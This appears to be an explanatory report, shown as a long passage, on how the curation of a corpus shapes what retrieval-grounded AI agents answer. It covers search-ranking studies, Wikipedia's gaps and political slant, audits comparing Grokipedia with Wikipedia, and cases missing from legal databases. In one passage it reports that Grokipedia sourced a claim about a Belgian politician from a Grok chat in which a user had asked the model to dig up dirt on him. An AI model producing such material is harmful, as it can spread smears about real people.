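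Zweig objects that the VMP formula adds the effects of two opposite manipulations, although a real search engine would favour only one side. The result can exceed 100%. If three groups of 600 people each started with 200 supporters of the favoured candidate and ended with 420, the VMP would be 660/600, or 110%. The early participants were Americans choosing between two Australian politicians they barely knew, so any information might have swayed them.

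The Indian experiment took place just before a real election with three candidates whom participants already knew. The number of people supporting the favoured candidate rose by 29 in a group of 709, 16 in a group of 688 and 32 in a group of 753. That is 2% to 4% of each group, though the VMP is 10.6%. The experiment had no comparison group with a neutral ranking. Epstein and Robertson got the 20% figure from the same experiment by leaving out people who had abandoned the favoured candidate. The 80% figure that Epstein has quoted in public describes one of many demographic subgroups, some of which will show extreme values by chance. Zweig's estimate of 2% to 4% seems the best guide for voters who know the candidates, and a shift of that size would still decide a close election.

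Epstein's group has continued to find the effect. Its paper *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* cites several full or partial replications. It also reports that in an earlier experiment, the 8.6% of participants who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than the rest did. People who notice bias may differ from others in many ways, so this doesn't prove that a warning would backfire. In *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, the VMP rose from 14.3% after one biased search to 22.6% after three. Zweig's objection applies to the size of both figures, but the rise suggests that repeated searches with the same slant have a cumulative effect.

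### What carries over to an agent

Omission affects agents too, and probably more than it affects newspaper readers. Someone in Peoria who missed the cardinal's complaint in the paper could have heard about it on the radio or at church, but an agent confined to one corpus has only its training to fall back on. People can also choose which outlets to read, while an agent that can search only the curator's collection has no other source to choose. *Influence of unknown media on public opinion* found that unfamiliar outlets sway people about as much as established ones do on the same issues, and that people are protected mainly because they avoid unfamiliar outlets.

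Prominence has a similar effect on news viewers and AI agents, but for different reasons. Iyengar and colleagues suggest that conspicuous stories capture a viewer's attention automatically. For an agent, prominence depends largely on a document's rank and how much of the context it takes up, and that space is limited, as it was on Mr. Gates's front page at eleven at night. Xiao and Yu's agents were more likely to adopt a wrong answer when the search engine listed it first, and Sun and colleagues found that models rely more on a passage when it is repeated. So a curator who admits ten documents on shops and one on air quality has set a kind of agenda, even if each document is balanced.

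The choice of aspects may carry over most directly, because the model writes its answer from the passages it receives. If most of them discuss the charge as a matter of air quality, the answer is likely to judge it by air quality. This resembles priming but has a different mechanism. Iyengar and colleagues attribute priming to human memory, since a week of stories about defence makes defence easier to call to mind. They could still measure the effect a day after the last broadcast. An agent without stored memory keeps nothing from earlier conversations, so a document can affect only the answers for which the system retrieves it.

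This difference doesn't necessarily favour the agent. The extra Twitter posts disappeared within a week because people moved on. A document in a corpus can influence an answer every time the system retrieves it, as strongly after a year as on the first day, until somebody removes it. In a knowledge base like Karpathy's, where the model rewrites its own pages as sources arrive, the influence can also grow, as it did for people after repeated searches.

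A model has no clear equivalent of loyalty to a party or a newspaper, but prior knowledge can make models, like people, less easily swayed. The viewers who argued with the news were the well-informed ones, and in the experiments on knowledge conflict, several models also accepted conflicting text less often on subjects their training had probably covered well.

Researchers could test agents with almost the same design Whitney and Becker used. They could give an agent two files of council documents, one split equally among housing, traffic, schools and crime and the other mostly about traffic, and ask it to name the city's most pressing problems. If its ranking changed with the proportions, the agent would be treating the curator's mix as a guide to the city's problems, as the Ohio editors treated the agencies' mix as a guide to the news.

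## What do encyclopaedias leave out, and does it reach the answers?

In a test like that one, the researchers would know what each file left out, because they had built both. Nobody has a complete record of the world, so researchers who study Wikipedia's gaps have to compare it with something else. These gaps can affect an agent in two ways, because agents often retrieve documents from Wikipedia and models are also trained on its text. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2025), in *Epistemic Substitution*, note that Wikipedia made up 3% of the weighted training mix of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. A subject that Wikipedia's editors neglect may therefore be poorly covered both in the documents an agent retrieves and in the data its model was trained on.

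### Measuring what is missing

To measure coverage bias, researchers first choose an outside yardstick, such as a biographical dictionary. They then look up every name on it in the encyclopaedia and compute a coverage rate for each group:

coverage rate = people on the list who have an article / people on the list

Suppose a list of 1,000 scientists contains 800 men and 200 women, and the encyclopaedia has articles on 720 of the men (90%) and 150 of the women (75%). Women make up 20% of the list but only 17% of the articles (150 of 870), and the editors' choices seem to account for the difference of three percentage points.

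The list used for comparison can have gaps too. If historians find that its compilers overlooked another 100 women of equal standing, women should be 300 of 1,100 names, or 27%, and the encyclopaedia's share is ten points too low. About seven of those points come from the list, which reflects what earlier writers thought worth recording, and only three from the encyclopaedia's editors. An encyclopaedia whose editors treated every name on the list alike would still fall about seven points short.

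Researchers then compare the existing articles by length, sources and wording. An encyclopaedia could have an article on every woman on the list and still describe most of them mainly through their husbands.

### Women and places in Wikipedia

Reagle and Rhue (2011), in *Gender Bias in Wikipedia and Britannica*, looked up thousands of people from six outside sources in both encyclopaedias. Wikipedia covered more of them, at greater length, and typically had more articles on women in absolute terms. But its omissions were more skewed towards women than Britannica's. Article length did not differ consistently between men and women in either work.

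*It's a Man's Wikipedia?* (Wagner, Garcia and colleagues, 2015) checked three lists of notable people against six language editions of Wikipedia and found that many of the editions covered women well. One of the lists, Pantheon, consists of people who already have Wikipedia articles in many languages, so good coverage of the women on it is unsurprising. Articles about women and men differed more clearly in their wording. In the English edition, an article that mentioned a divorce was 4.4 times as likely to be about a woman as about a man.

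Neither result shows whether editors or their sources caused the gap. *Ms. Categorized* (Tripodi, 2021) helps separate the two. Fewer than 19% of the more than 1.5 million biographies on English Wikipedia were about women, but past discrimination, thin sources and editors' choices all contribute to that figure. Tripodi therefore looked at nominations for deletion, and found that editors nominated biographies of women who met Wikipedia's criteria for inclusion more often than biographies of men. Those women had enough published sources to qualify, so this part of the bias came from the editors.

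The geographical gaps are larger. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute mapped 3.3 million articles with coordinates from 44 language editions of Wikipedia, and just over half fell inside a circle containing about 2.5% of the world's land. *Uneven Geographies of User-Generated Information* (Graham, Hogan and colleagues, 2014) found that a few conditions, such as a country's population and internet access, explained much of the variation, but some parts of the world had far fewer articles than those conditions predicted. It concluded that a better internet connection is necessary but not sufficient. Wikipedia also requires published sources, so even a willing editor will struggle to write about a town that newspapers and scholars have ignored.

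When asked for a region's most important scientists, an agent that searches only Wikipedia can list only people who have articles there. A short list looks the same whether the region had few scientists or few Wikipedia editors.

### Political slant in Wikipedia and Britannica

There is no list of correct political opinions to check articles against, so the business-school economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu used the language of the US Congress. Some phrases are far more common in one party's speeches than in the other's. Republicans talk about the "death tax", for example, where Democrats say "estate tax". They counted such phrases to place each article on a scale between the parties.

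In *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), Greenstein and Zhu applied this measure to about 28,000 Wikipedia articles on American politics. The early articles leaned Democratic on average. Wikipedia's average lean shrank over the following decade, mostly because people added new articles that slanted the other way. Most articles kept roughly the slant they started with.

If the passages an agent retrieves all come from one old article with a strong slant, an opposite slant in an article it never opens makes no difference to its answer.

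Greenstein and Zhu (2018) then compared 3,918 pairs of articles on the same political topics in Wikipedia and Britannica, in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* They measured slant, which is negative for Democratic language and positive for Republican, and bias, which is the size of the slant regardless of direction. Two articles with slants of −0.2 and +0.2 have an average slant of zero but an average bias of 0.2. Wikipedia's articles slanted more towards the Democrats than Britannica's and were more biased, but they were also longer, and per word the two hardly differed in bias. The more often people had revised a Wikipedia article, the smaller its gap with its Britannica counterpart.

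The number of revisions matters, but so does who makes them, because a hundred like-minded editors could revise an article without changing its slant. In *Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd* (2021), Greenstein, Gu and Zhu followed individual contributors and found that they tended to edit articles slanted against their own views. The content became more moderate over time, and 80% to 90% of that change came from the most partisan contributors doing less. The rest came from people moderating their own writing. This only helps when people with opposing views edit the article, so it does little for an obscure article with a handful of editors.

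### Grokipedia, a different curator for the same subjects

On 27 October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by its language model, Grok. Musk presented it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considered politically biased. It started with about 885,000 articles, nearly all with a Wikipedia counterpart, so we can compare how different curators cover largely the same subjects.

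xAI did not choose those subjects evenly. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, estimated that a rarely viewed Wikipedia page had a 0.5% chance of a place in Grokipedia, against 83% for a very popular one. A subject that few people look up in English could thus lose its place a second time, although the site has since grown to more than six million articles.

Much of Grokipedia's text came from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected almost the whole launch version and found that 56% of its articles carried a notice that they adapted Wikipedia's text under a Creative Commons licence. Comparing the two encyclopaedias passage by passage using embeddings, they found an average similarity of 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for the others. Some articles without the notice were also copies, and one reproduced a Wikipedia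 typing error. Hadad and colleagues found that Grok was more likely to rewrite pages with many references and recent disputes. Even on politics and conspiracy theories, the rewritten accounts mostly kept the same actors and the same relations between them.

How Grok writes the rest is not public. *LLMpedia* (2026) reports signs that it retrieves documents first. One published article still contained the model's internal tool calls, and others blended several people into one. Bill Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, writes in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) that Grokipedia had merged him with a baseball coach of the same name. Other agents now retrieve from Grokipedia, which would itself be the output of a retrieval-grounded agent if Grok works this way.

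### A different mix of sources

Wikipedia's editors keep a public list that grades about 880 websites they have often argued over. Triedman and Mantzarlis checked Wikipedia and Grokipedia against it. Grokipedia's articles without a Creative Commons licence were 3.2 times as likely as their Wikipedia counterparts to cite at least one source that the list grades "generally unreliable".

That ratio overstates the difference in quality, because Grokipedia's articles were much longer and cited about twice as many sources. "Generally unreliable" sources made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations and 2.9% of Wikipedia's. If each citation has a 2.9% chance of being unreliable, an article with ten citations has a 25% chance of including at least one unreliable source, and an article with twenty has a 44% chance. If the rate also rises to 5.4%, the chance for twenty citations is 67%. Length alone would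 therefore produce a good part of the gap, but it cannot explain the difference in citations to websites that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, which appeared in 0.9% of Wikipedia's versions and 11.7% of Grokipedia's.

The list is also Wikipedia's own, so Grokipedia was bound to score worse on it. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with ratings that other researchers had combined from several outside assessments of news sites. Well-rated sites supplied 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's, a smaller gap in the same direction. Both sets of ratings leave most of the cited websites unrated.

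The mix of sources has since changed, or at least looks different with a better method. Mehdizadeh and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs of articles in September 2026, chosen from the pages that Wikipedia's editors revised most, and had a model sort almost 600,000 citations into eight types. News made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's. Academic sources made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations, about 2.7 times Grokipedia's share. Grokipedia's share of user-generated content, such as posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times Wikipedia's, and its share of material from campaign groups and think tanks was 2.7 times Wikipedia's.

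This contradicts the earlier work on academic sources, which found that 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited websites were academic, compared with only two of Wikipedia's. But Triedman and Mantzarlis classified websites, and about a tenth of the Wikipedia citations in the later sample link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive. Classifying by website does not count these books as scholarship. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the books themselves. Their figures are the better guide to the current version, at least for heavily edited subjects.

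### Which way the two encyclopaedias lean

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, July 2026) audited 1,394 pairs of articles about people who had served in governments around the world. Four models (Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek) rated each article from −2, strongly biased against the politician, to +2, strongly biased in favour. Political scientists had already scored the politicians' parties on nine dimensions, so the models had no part in deciding who counted as right-wing.

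The judges rated Grokipedia's articles as biased in 39% of cases and Wikipedia's in 29.7%. In both, the bias was more often favourable than hostile. All four judges, including Grok, which wrote Grokipedia, found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. The table gives the change in rating for a politician whose party scores one standard deviation higher on a dimension, with the other dimensions held constant.

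| The politician's party | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Is further right on the economy | No clear effect | +0.221 |
| Is more committed to political pluralism | No clear effect | +0.119 |
| Gives more support to LGBT equality | +0.077 | −0.095 |
| Gives more support to women's equality at work | No clear effect | −0.050 |

These leans are modest, since a shift of 0.221 is less than a quarter of one step on the five-point scale. But ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's.

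The weak point is the use of AI models as judges. Claude called 25% of articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%, and Vlahos and colleagues did not compare any of the judges with human readers. The prompt also took its definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's policy, but removing the definition left 86% of the ratings in a small test unchanged, which answers that objection. The models may still treat Wikipedia's tone as neutral because they were trained on so much of its text.

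Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a classifier to judge whether the author of each sentence seemed to support conservatives or liberals, rather than rating favour. They applied it to the biographies of 1,614 American politicians, 1,022 of whom also had a left–right score based on votes in Congress. In both encyclopaedias, the author's apparent lean rose with the politician's score, about twice as steeply in Grokipedia (0.437 per unit against 0.210).

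They express the difference between the two encyclopaedias as:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × politician's score

For a conservative at +0.5, Grokipedia's biography is 0.18 further right than Wikipedia's. For a liberal at −0.4, it is 0.02 further left, and the shift is zero at about −0.3. Grokipedia exaggerates both conservative and liberal leanings, but the effect is much bigger for Republicans, nine in ten of whom have biographies further right than their Wikipedia ones. Republicans in races where Musk's political organisation spent heavily showed no extra shift.

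The classifier cannot distinguish a sentence that reports a senator's opposition to abortion from one that endorses it, so it may rate a neutral report as conservative. This probably explains part of Wikipedia's slope of 0.210, and it may explain some of Grokipedia's steeper slope if Grokipedia describes politicians' positions at greater length.

### The case against each

Critics of Wikipedia object first to its sources. They argue that if editors discourage citations to an outlet, views that appear mainly in that outlet get little space, however many people hold them. Similarly, Musk argues that an encyclopaedia that treats the established press as its authority becomes an extension of that press. Larry Sanger, who helped Jimmy Wales start Wikipedia and wrote several of its core policies, returned as an editor in September 2025 with "Nine Theses" for reform, according to The Signpost (2025),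 the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors. He wants to abolish the source blacklists and allow competing articles on the same subject.

Wikipedia's political articles began with a Democratic slant, and the July audit found some favour towards socially liberal politicians. Vlahos and colleagues also cite a 2024 report by David Rozado for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found that Wikipedia's articles associate right-of-centre public figures with somewhat more negative sentiment. Sentiment is an ambiguous measure of bias, since an article about a politician convicted of fraud should be negative. Still, editors who share a background may not notice what they leave out. Adair found no errors in the Wikipedia article about him, but he also found no criticism of his work.

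Grokipedia's supporters can also argue that departing from Wikipedia's position is a fault only if that position was right. Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, compared 17,790 pairs of articles and found that, where the texts differed most, Grokipedia's news sources were further to the right than Wikipedia's, though still mostly left-leaning.

Critics of Grokipedia object partly to its quality. Adair counted 32 errors in the 5,600-word article that was really about him. The launch version cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times, while Wikipedia did not cite it at all. It also linked to more than a thousand conversations with the Grok chatbot. One claim about a Belgian politician came from a chat in which a user had asked Grok to dig up dirt on him.

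Wikipedia and Grokipedia also differ in who can correct them. Wikipedia's disputes are public, and a reader who disagrees can change the article. Grokipedia's readers can only send suggestions, which Grok accepts or rejects. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) examined 34,519 pages that had received suggestions and found no decision on any of them after about 24 April. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. For about 480 articles, archived copies from before and after that date had identical text. The article on SpaceX still did not mention that the company had gone public in June, though several readers had pointed this out.

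Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair. For the five months before that, an agent with Grokipedia as its corpus would have had no sign that updates had stopped. Wikipedia articles can also go stale, but no single company can stop all editing there by halting one system.

### From the encyclopaedia to the answer

AI systems already cite both Grokipedia and Wikipedia. DiResta and Robertson quote a March 2026 count by Ahrefs, a search-marketing firm, of about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers and roughly 25 million of Wikipedia. The count does not show whether the choice of encyclopaedia changed what the answers said.

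No published experiment seems to have tested the same agent on the same questions with Wikipedia as its corpus in one run and Grokipedia in the other. The closest study concerns Wikipedia's language editions, which have different editors. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) asked GPT-4o who owns disputed territories, with and without retrieved Wikipedia passages. Without passages, GPT-4o said the Spratly Islands belonged to Vietnam when asked in English, Malay, Tagalog or Vietnamese, and to China when asked in Chinese. When it was given English passages, its answers to the Chinese questions changed to Vietnam. Most of those passages took no side, so slant does not obviously explain the change. Reading English may have led the model to answer as it does in English.

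*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) compared vectors for single words trained on Chinese Wikipedia with those trained on Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopaedia that checks edits before publication. The two sets associated words such as "democracy" with very different adjectives. Retrieval uses a related kind of vector, so the encyclopaedia used to train an embedding model could affect which documents rank highly, though the study did not test that.

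Several inferences remain untested. Yang and colleagues showed that accurate but one-sided passages change a model's answers, which suggests that Grokipedia's stretched biographies would too. But their passages argued for a position, whereas an encyclopaedia mostly slants through emphasis and word choice, and a model may remove some of that slant when it summarises. Training could also weaken the effect of replacing Wikipedia with Grokipedia, because a model that learned about a politician from Wikipedia can compare Grokipedia's account with what it learned, but has no separate account to compare with Wikipedia's. No one has measured whether agents give worse answers about the women and places that Wikipedia covers poorly, or whether they admit when they find nothing.

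The politicians Koch and Posztos studied would make a good test. Researchers could give an agent each politician's biography from each encyclopaedia, ask it to assess the politician's record, and plot the difference between the two assessments against the voting scores. If the framing affects the answers, the difference should rise with the scores. Subjects whose articles are nearly identical in both encyclopaedias would serve as a control, because their two assessments should barely differ.

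## What do legal databases leave out?

Courts, unlike encyclopaedias, have a complete list of their own work. Every lawsuit in an American federal court has a docket, a numbered record of each step in the case, so researchers can look up docket numbers in a legal database and count the missing cases. The best-known databases, Westlaw and Lexis, are commercial products whose publishers now sell AI assistants that answer from them.

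### How a case reaches the database

Suppose an employee sues a firm for discrimination. If the two sides settle or the employee gives up, there may be no judgment. If the case continues, the judge may rule orally or in writing, and then chooses whether to submit a written opinion for publication. The publisher then decides whether to add it to the database. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (Siegelman and Donohue, 1990) estimates how many federal employment cases remain after each step.

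| Step | Who decides | Share of all cases that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| An employee files a lawsuit | The employee | 100% |
| A judge rules on it | Both sides, by not settling or giving up | 40–60% |
| The judge writes an opinion | The judge | 35% |
| The judge submits it for publication | The judge | 12–22% |
| Lexis loads it | The publisher | 12–22% |

These figures are rough, and Siegelman and Donohue call the table hypothetical. The publisher leaves out almost nothing, but the evidence for that is a phone call in which the company behind Lexis said it published everything it received. On this account, litigants and judges decide most of what the database leaves out, usually for reasons unrelated to the database.

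Siegelman and Donohue count a case as published if Lexis has any opinion from it, but federal appeals courts label an opinion "unpublished" to signal that it doesn't bind later courts. Westlaw and Lexis carry many of these opinions. Brown, Ford and colleagues (2022) report in *Is Unpublished Unequal?* that federal judges resolved more than 87% of appeals with unpublished opinions over five years.

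### Employment cases in Chicago

Siegelman and Donohue started with all 4,310 employment discrimination cases filed in the federal court for the Chicago area between July 1972 and December 1986. Lexis had an opinion from 867 of them, or 20.1%. The share rose from 6% of the cases filed in 1974 to 27% of those filed in 1986. In samples from seven courts, the share ranged from 5.5% in Atlanta and New Orleans to 30.1% in New York. New York handled 22% of the seven courts' closed civil cases but supplied 39% of their opinions on Lexis.

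The researchers then went through the court's own files for 114 Chicago cases that were on Lexis and 105 that were not.

| | On Lexis | Not on Lexis |
|---|---|---|
| Ended in a settlement | 35% | 68% |
| Was a certified class action | 13.1% | 1.9% |
| Included a claim under the age discrimination law | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| Led to an appeal | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Average thickness of the file | 5.2 inches | 2.0 inches |
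| Average award per plaintiff | $47,907 | $12,375 |

The awards come from fewer than 20 cases in each group, but the overall pattern is clear. Complicated cases with uncertain outcomes are harder to settle, and a new point of law gives a judge a reason to publish.

Scholars who relied on the visible cases drew conclusions that don't hold for the rest. One studied appeals and concluded that women often act collectively against discrimination, but in a national sample of 356 sex discrimination lawsuits, only 58 (16%) had more than one plaintiff.

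### How the missing cases change a win rate

Suppose an employee's lawyer asks an assistant how often employees win discrimination cases in this court. In the sample of cases on Lexis, plaintiffs won 9 and defendants won 61, a plaintiffs' win rate of 12.9%. In the sample of cases not on Lexis, plaintiffs won 1 and defendants won 29, a rate of 3.3%. We can estimate the rate for the whole court by scaling each sample up to the number of cases it represents.

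| | On Lexis | Not on Lexis | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases filed | 867 | 3,443 | 4,310 |
| Cases that either side won | 867 × 70/112 = 542 | 3,443 × 30/103 = 1,003 | 1,545 |
| Cases that the plaintiff won | 867 × 9/112 = 70 | 3,443 × 1/103 = 33 | 103 |
| Plaintiffs' win rate | 12.9% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

An assistant that counted every case on Lexis correctly would still report a win rate nearly double the court's actual rate. The samples are slightly smaller because the outcome table omits four cases. The scaling is a new calculation from Siegelman and Donohue's figures.

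The 6.7% is uncertain because it depends heavily on the single plaintiff who won in the second sample. If that plaintiff had lost, the overall rate would be 4.5%, and if one more plaintiff in that sample had won, it would be 8.8%. Siegelman and Donohue calculate that if the two groups had the same win rate, a gap as large as the one between 12.9% and 3.3% would still arise by chance about 15% of the time.

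Settlements probably matter more to the employee than the win rate, since many plaintiffs who settle receive something. On Lexis, 35% of the cases ended in a settlement. Scaling up in the same way gives 61% for the whole court, although Siegelman and Donohue's count may include some cases that plaintiffs dropped. The assistant could correct both figures if it knew how the cases were selected and what happened in the missing ones, but it can't find out from Lexis what happened in the missing ones.

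### Later counts

Three decades later, researchers could read dockets online through PACER, the federal courts' system, which charges fees. In *Mapping the Iceberg*, Boyd, Kim and Schlanger (2020) used data on lawsuits by the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. They compared what a researcher would see in published opinions, in everything on Westlaw or Lexis, and on PACER. The three sources showed very different numbers of cases and motions. The choice of source could also change findings about how often litigants succeed and whether judges' rulings differ by the party of the president who appointed them.

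Reinert (2019), in *Measuring Selection Bias in Publicly Available Judicial Opinions*, studied only rulings on requests to dismiss a lawsuit at the start because it states no valid legal claim. The study found that Westlaw and Lexis over-represented certain decisions, courts and kinds of case.

*Missing Decisions* (McAlister, 2021) compared legal databases with the federal appeals courts' own counts of the appeals they had decided on the merits. Of about 34,000 such decisions in one twelve-month period, about 27% were not on Westlaw, Lexis or Bloomberg Law. The gap was at least a quarter in most circuits (the regional appeals courts), and in some years it reached 40% overall. If the missing decisions were all unpublished ones, which made up about 88% of the total, the databases lacked roughly three in ten of those. Until recently, most lawyers and scholars had assumed that the databases were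 nearly complete, and a Westlaw reference attorney had told researchers by email that only sealed decisions were likely to be absent. The databases may have filled some of the gap since.

The databases probably miss some decisions because of how judges label them. Courts make decisions issued as "opinions" available free of charge, and the databases collect them. Those issued as "judgments" usually stay on PACER, and the databases don't routinely pay the fees to retrieve them. Judges choose the label case by case, and some "judgments" contain real legal reasoning.

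People with few resources seem to be over-represented among the missing cases, including litigants without lawyers, criminal defendants and noncitizens. *Invisible Adjudication* (Kagan, Gill and Marouf, 2018) found that Westlaw lacked many unpublished decisions in immigration appeals, and in some circuits most of them. An agent that searches Westlaw will therefore find more evidence of how appeals courts treat companies than of how they treat immigrants.

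The choice of what to publish can also distort comparisons between judges. Suppose two panels each hear 100 appeals by employees and rule for the employee in 20. The first panel publishes 10 of its 20 rulings for employees, the second publishes 2, and each publishes 8 of its other 80 rulings. In the published opinions, employees win 10 of 18 appeals (56%) before the first panel and 2 of 10 (20%) before the second, although the panels rule for employees equally often.

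In *The Problem of Data Bias*, Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore (2020) analysed the text of more than 150,000 appeals opinions published from 1970 to 2010. They found strong evidence that the kinds of cases panels published were related to the judges' party affiliations. Some apparent effects of politics on rulings may therefore be effects of politics on which opinions get published, and an agent that reads only published opinions cannot tell the two apart.

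British courts have discretion over which judgments to publish too. *LLM vs. Lawyers* (Izzidien, Sargeant and Steffek, 2024) cites a study of 5,408 Administrative Court judgments from 2015 to 2020, all identified by a commercial subscription service. The British and Irish Legal Information Institute's free website had only 55% of them. This court hears challenges to the decisions of public bodies, so the council's staff might well ask an assistant how often the court overturns schemes like the driving charge. The answer could depend on whether the council pays for a subscription. The 55% figure may be too high, because the subscription service could also have missed some judgments.

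### The same search in six systems

Two databases with identical contents can still give an agent different documents, because they rank them differently. Mart (2017), in *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact*, separated the effect of ranking from the effect of which cases a database includes. Research assistants ran 50 searches in Westlaw, Lexis Advance, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Ravel and Casetext, restricting each search to the reported cases of one federal jurisdiction. All six systems held almost the same cases for those searches. Their coverage differed only in the earliest years, and only two of the 3,000 results were from before 1933.

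On average, 40% of the top-ten cases appeared in only one system's list, 25% in two, 15% in three and 9.5% in four. Slightly under 7% appeared in five or six. The percentages don't quite add up to 100, and Mart's introduction gives the 7% as the share that all six systems returned, but the overlap is small either way. The number of hits also varied, with one search returning 25 cases in one system and 1,730 in another.

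The assistants also judged whether each case would be useful for the legal question behind the search. They rated 67% of Westlaw's top-ten results as relevant, 57% of Lexis's and between 40% and 45% of the other four systems'. They agreed with one another only moderately, so small differences between systems mean little. Mart speculates that Westlaw benefits from more than a century of human editors sorting cases by topic.

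A system's rankings also change over time. Mart ran one search, "right to receive information", in 2013 and again in 2016. Seven of Lexis's top ten results in 2016 had not been in the top ten in 2013, although the database already held all seven cases then.

The systems above are from a decade ago, but *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) ran a similar comparison with current methods. Every test used the same corpus, a criminal law handbook from the Australian state of Victoria, split into 4,876 passages. The comparison combined three embedding models with two language models and used 100 questions.

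| Embedding model | Correct answers with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct answers with GPT-5.2 | Found the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 95% | 93% | 86% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 77% | 76% | 52% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 75% | 73% | 53% |

If we split the variation in correct answers as we did when comparing corpora and models earlier, the embedding model accounts for about 99% and the language model for about 1%. Butler and Butler's company makes Kanon 2, and they worded the questions to differ as much as possible from the passages that answer them, which favours a strong embedding model. The two language models were also close in ability. Still, these choices alone are unlikely to explain a gap of about 20 points.

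Ranking errors are easier to fix than omissions, because another query or a second system can find a case that the first search ranked fortieth.

### What legal AI tools answer from

People who build legal AI tools usually narrow the collection further. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) describes a tool for the part of Dutch insolvency law on undoing transactions that harm creditors. Its builders started with more than 270,000 published civil-law decisions and kept the 846 that mention any of three articles of the bankruptcy act. The filter is sensible, but it drops any decision that discusses the doctrine without citing one of the articles.

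*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a tool that searches earlier briefs, internal documents and public directives but excludes general case law. Its designers point out that higher courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions, and that software cannot yet reliably detect which ones. Leaving out case law protects defenders from relying on overturned cases. But public defenders' briefs argue for the defendant, so the tool is a poor place to look for the prosecution's best argument.

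Some builders are limited to the documents they can get. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of RAG on Canadian law, used a public dataset that covered only 11 sources, mostly from British Columbia, Ontario, the federal courts and refugee law. The researchers added decisions from a private company to cover more of the country.

*Falkor-IRAC* (2026) describes an Indian system that blocks an answer if its collection cannot support the citations. This prevents the model from inventing cases, but the collection has only 51 cases, so the system treats a real but unreported order the same way as an invented one. The user at least learns that the system could not verify the claim, which is more useful than a confident answer from a collection with gaps.

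Leaving out a type of source can also make a contested question look settled. *Generating Legal Commentaries from Case Databases via Retrieval, Clustering, and Generation* (2026) reports on a system that writes commentaries on German law using only court decisions. The commentaries reported no conflicts of opinion. The researchers attribute this to the absence of legal scholarship, where many of the opposing arguments appear. In German law, a ruling of the Federal Court of Justice has in theory no more weight than a scholar's argument, so a lawyer who wants to challenge the usual view would need the scholarship that the collection lacks.

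It is less clear how much a better collection improves the answers. In *GPBam*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) gave models 81 practice cases for the German state law examination and asked for a full legal opinion on each. Without retrieved documents, 32 models scored between 4.8 and 76.4 out of 100. Seven of them also wrote opinions with retrieved statutes, in set-ups that varied the search method, the number of passages and whether the collection held only federal statutes or Bavarian ones as well. The best set-up found nearly three times as many of the relevant provisions as the worst, but none raised a model's score by more than 4.1 points. Even supplying the statutes that the reference solution cites raised scores by only 2 to 6 points.

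Models that could recite more statutes from memory wrote much better opinions, with a rank correlation of 0.92. This may be because they knew the law, or because stronger models are better at both tasks. Zubaer and colleagues also cite earlier work on German employment contracts, where the full text of legal sources helped a little and condensed examination guidelines helped more.

GPBam and Legal RAG Bench seem to give conflicting results on the value of retrieval, possibly because their tasks differ. Each Legal RAG Bench question depends on one passage in a specialised handbook. A GPBam examination case needs about 52 provisions, many of them from well-known statutes that a strong model has probably read many times. The experiments on knowledge conflict likewise found that several models relied more on documents when the subject was obscure. Court decisions missing from databases are among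 the most obscure legal texts, so the collection should matter more for them than it did for the statutes. Neither GPBam nor Legal RAG Bench tested this, because neither removed court decisions from a collection.

### Do the missing decisions matter if they carry little authority?

A lawyer might reply that a database can do without most of these decisions. An unpublished opinion from a federal appeals court is not binding precedent, and its reasoning is usually short. An agent asked to state a legal rule needs the leading cases, and the databases have those. Adding thousands of brief, routine rulings could make its answers worse by filling its search results with near-duplicates. Siegelman and Donohue accept part of this. They note that *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that job requirements that look neutral can be discriminatory, matters far more than its share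 of the docket suggests.

The reply works for many questions about what the rule is, but it has weaknesses even there. Since 2007, lawyers have been able to cite unpublished federal appeals decisions, and a court may find one persuasive even if it isn't bound by it. Low authority also results partly from the selection, because the judges who decide a case also decide whether it will count as a precedent. Circuits vary widely in how much they publish. According to Kagan and colleagues, one circuit published less than 4% of its decisions, while *The Bottom of the Iceberg* names the Seventh Circuit as the one with the smallest share of unpublished opinions. The same ruling could therefore become a precedent in one circuit and not in another. Siegelman and Donohue cite a study of the federal trial court in Minnesota that found little relationship between how important lawyers considered a case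 and whether it led to a published opinion.

A ruling's authority is irrelevant to questions about what usually happens, such as how often employees win, how many cases settle or how often judges overturn a council's decision. For these questions, a routine ruling counts as much as a landmark one, so a collection of leading cases will give the wrong frequencies.

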